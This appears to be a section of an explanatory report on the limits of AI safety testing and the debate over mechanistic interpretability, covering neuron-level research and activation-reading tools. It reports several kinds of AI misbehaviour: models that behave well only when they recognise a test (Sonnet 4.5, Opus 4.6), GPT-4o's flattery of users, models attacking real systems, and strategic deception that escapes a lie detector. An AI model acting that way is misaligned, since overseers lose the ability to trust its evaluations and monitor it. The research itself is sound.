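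Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These employees may have seen evidence that outsiders have not, but "many" is imprecise, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to reporters. UK AISI's own summary in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is that "alignment is not solved".

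### The warning signs in safety claims

Anyone who infers from tests that found no problems that a model is safe to use is extending the results beyond the conditions tested. Developers cannot avoid this completely, because some conditions of use lie in the future, but they can state which conditions they tested and limit the claim to similar ones. Mythos 5 shows how far a model's behaviour can change when a test includes something that earlier tests left out.

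Tests that can distinguish between explanations of a model's behaviour are also scarce. A model may behave well in an evaluation because it is well aligned or because it recognises that it is being evaluated. Similarly, it may fail an exam because the knowledge was removed or because the knowledge is still there but hidden. Researchers have begun to run such tests, for instance by suppressing signs that the model recognises the evaluation or by trying to recover the knowledge, but much of the reported improvement in newer models has not yet passed one. A falling rate of misbehaviour is a practical success, but it does not by itself prove that alignment has improved.

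Auditing exercises check the instruments on known cases, but they cover few kinds of fault, and testers have done poorly in some exercises. Anthropic's first account of its own incidents relied on an untested assumption about what Claude believed, but the company tested that assumption within months and withdrew it.

A claim of "very low" risk is strong if readers take it as a prediction of how a model will behave, although the researchers who run the tests often describe the tests' limits plainly. Of the signs of premature closure, only the disappearance of a rival hypothesis is clearly absent, because prominent people, including some inside the companies that build these models, argue that the models may not be safe.

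## Whether giving up on understanding models would be premature too

Sceptics can also close a question too early. Doctors stopped looking for bacteria before anyone had ruled them out, and many AI researchers treated Minsky and Papert's guess about networks with many layers as if it had been proved. Both dismissals were harmful mistakes. The claim that nobody will ever fully understand a large neural network therefore needs as much scrutiny as the claim that somebody already does.

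The dispute is mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's parts do and how they combine. Between May 2025 and December 2026, two critics argued that the goal itself was a mistake, and the teams working on it at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved towards more practical work without making that argument.

### The argument that the goal is mistaken

The critics, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott, compare neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Meteorologists and psychologists study patterns at a higher level. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

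Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If a description that short captured what the model does, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A summary would also leave out rare cases, where the danger often lies.

A paragraph can't stand in for a whole model, but an explanation can take other forms. Engineers understand operating systems without keeping the whole system in mind, because they can look up the part they need. Whether a large network divides into parts this way is an open question. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that it is only an assumption that models reason in steps a human could grasp, but the opposite is an assumption too. The small networks that learned modular addition did turn out to use steps humans can grasp, though researchers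 still argue about how to describe them.

The comparison with weather is fair, but forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and nobody gets such frequent feedback about an AI model's rare failures.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2021 study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different set of texts. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They want the research to receive fewer resources, though not to end entirely, and think "we should assume it will not work out".

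That record is strong evidence against the methods people have tried but weaker evidence against the goal, just as Rosenow's failures were evidence against a streptococcal cause but not against every bacterial cause. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, which detects and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives.

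### Two laboratories that changed their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Neel Nanda, who had worked out the clock algorithm, and his colleagues had changed direction. They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own work. Sparse autoencoders left part of the activations unexplained, with no sign that the gap would close. When researchers removed one component, others sometimes compensated, which made the result hard to interpret. Most methods also worked poorly on long chains of thought and on models that act through other software, the cases that now mattered most.

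The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years. It chose practical tasks where success would be obvious, and decided to try the simplest methods first. It still called reverse-engineering "one bet among several", and did not call ambitious work useless or ask anyone to stop, but it argued that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good elsewhere. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises Nanda's view more starkly, writing that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

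Anthropic's team had also aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Another is that such work has become more urgent. Models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, so monitors may have to read their activations. People investigating incidents in which models attacked real systems also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

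Both laboratories changed what they pursue without rejecting the goal, and their choices look reasonable. But Widrow's decision to leave multilayer networks for antennas was reasonable too, and a series of such decisions left almost nobody working on how to train those networks. This risk of neglect is greater when the researchers who change direction are employed by the companies that own the leading models, since outsiders usually cannot access the weights. So far, though, the question remains open, and other groups are still trying to explain networks from their parts. Some of the most ambitious claims date from the autumn of 2026.

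### Potts's replies to the sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University responds to several kinds of sceptic. Some think that the best models are bound to be uninterpretable, because a faithful explanation has to become as complicated as the thing it explains. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. This is only half convincing, since nobody designs what the parts of a trained network do, and the study of the microprocessor showed that complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding it.

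Other sceptics think AI is engineering and can advance without theory. Potts sees this as a case for waiting, and says those who hold this view should hope somebody else is developing the theory. He also disputes the claim that interpretability has never improved a model. For example, researchers discovered induction heads, components that help a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and this led to better designs for a rival type of language model.

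Potts concedes that he has no success story on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or solve the problem. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing for now, but he would also invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

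That time came within weeks, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to recognise Anthropic's tests. According to Google DeepMind's team, the measured rate of misalignment rose from zero to about 8 per cent once researchers suppressed that recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's internal activity. This was a success for working inside a model, but not for reverse-engineering, because the best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and sparse autoencoders did no better.

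Potts ends with a list of fields that people once dismissed as obscure or irrelevant, including number theory and neural networks. The list, like Laudan's list of failed theories, is not a random sample, so it shows that dismissal can be a mistake but not how often it is one.

### The return to single neurons

Researchers have already given up on one approach to understanding networks and then reconsidered. They first tried to explain networks in terms of single neurons, the hidden units of a network, but largely abandoned this approach because one neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that in a 2023 Anthropic study, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons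 interpretable on its most generous measure. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as those autoencoders, which undercut one reason for preferring the autoencoders. In November, two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program went further, by asking what a neuron does rather than what makes it fire. Each layer of neurons adds

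a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

to a running total that later layers read. Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is a fixed list of weights. A neuron can therefore respond to many kinds of text, but it always pushes the total along the same line.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

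Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

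The original objection was that a neuron responds to different things on different occasions, and these findings address a slightly different question. Someone who used the "John" neuron to detect discussion of the Bible would still get false alarms from texts about password cracking.

The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without training anything new. These neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that had been trained into a model, and helped show how unlearning can leave knowledge in place.

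Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the bolder claim that he and others misread the early evidence. When they studied the image network InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later design improvements, and considers 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of a language model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He calls this a working hypothesis and admits that the figure depends on what counts as one job. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

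His colleagues have published more detailed tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they studied to zero, and the model's error rose by only 2.9 per cent. A judge given a written description of a neuron could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

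Their figures on sparsity come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text if their error may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. Explaining one behaviour may take only a small fraction of these. But an account of nearly everything a model does with a single word would be long even if the neurons were clean, which is part of what Hendrycks and Hiscott predicted.

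AlexNet, an older image network, also provides contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. AlexNet may have had design problems like those Cammarata blames in InceptionV1, but somebody would have to test that.

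In 2023 researchers had good reason to doubt that neurons were interpretable, since the best measurements indicated that few were. They had less reason to conclude that networks must be untangled before anyone can study them, because they had mostly measured what makes a neuron fire and had not tested the rival explanation that a neuron does one thing in response to many inputs. The new results have not settled the matter either. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns a model has to learn on the spot. An explanation should predict what a model will do with such inputs better than reading the prompt does.

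### Tools that work without an explanation

If full understanding is far off, developers could rely on tools that work for reasons nobody knows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one. A language model translates an activation into text, a second model rebuilds the activation from that text, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. Training does not directly reward text for being true or even readable, yet the text reads like a description of what the model under study is processing, and it became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so.

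*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post critical of this approach, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement, and that the translator may invent thoughts the model never had. This is a serious objection to using the text as proof, but a weaker one to using it only as a lead, because investigators who check a false lead lose only time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods.

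People can rely on a useful tool without understanding it, then, when they can check each result independently, or when they use it under the conditions they tested it in and soon find out if it fails. Aspirin meets this standard because patients can tell whether their pain has gone, but the heart drugs did not, because doctors were tracking heartbeats instead of deaths.

The missing explanation matters once conditions change, as they can with a new model or training method. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly admits to itself that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically without them. A developer who knew what the detector responds to could predict this failure before it happened, which the benchmark score alone would not allow.

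The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 has a related weakness. Subtracting a pattern from a model's activations may reveal how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test, but the subtraction could also cause bad behaviour by itself. The team at Google DeepMind calls telling these apart a core difficulty. The subtraction also only partly removed the model's recognition of tests. The 8 per cent figure showed that a score of zero could not be trusted, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

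In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team sensibly limits what it expects from interpretability, which it considers good at producing insights but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore hopes to gather evidence about why a model took a particular harmful action, and does not try to prove that a model is aligned. Partial understanding can support conclusions about a single action, but a proof of alignment requires an explanation that leaves out nothing important.

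### The costs of the two errors

Closing a question too early and keeping it open too long both waste research time. Astronomers spent decades looking for Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist. Google DeepMind's team believes its work on sparse autoencoders went much more slowly than it could have because, in 2024, the team measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations rather than by how useful they were. Researchers who spend years on a complete account of a model are also not building the monitors that developers need now.

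Still, abandoning a good idea is a harder mistake to discover than continuing with a bad one. A group that continues a failing line of research keeps producing evidence of the failure, and can stop at any time. When everyone abandons a good idea, nobody produces the evidence that would reveal the mistake. The lack of results then looks like confirmation, as it did when Newell and Simon cited the absence of competitors as support for symbolic AI. Skills and tools also disappear, which makes the work harder to restart.

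How much to spend on understanding models depends on how likely the work is to succeed and how soon. Suppose, for illustration, that ambitious reverse-engineering has a 5 per cent chance of success, and that a success has an even chance of coming soon enough to matter. The chance of a useful success is then 2.5 per cent, so it is worth trying if a useful success would be worth more than 40 times the cost of the work. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years would think a success much less likely to come in time. Two people can therefore agree about how hard the problem is and disagree about whether to work on it.

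The first few research groups also add more than the fiftieth, since without them nobody would notice if the odds of success improved. Moving most researchers to urgent problems is therefore much easier to defend than moving all of them. For the same reason, Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice to assume that mechanistic interpretability will fail is sound for a developer planning safety measures, who should not count on a breakthrough, but it is a poor reason for a whole field to stop looking for one.

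Studying the inside of a model is also starting to take less human labour. The work on Chinchilla in 2023 took people months, whereas Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions. If such agents prove reliable, a 2025 judgement that reverse-engineering takes too much labour may already be out of date.
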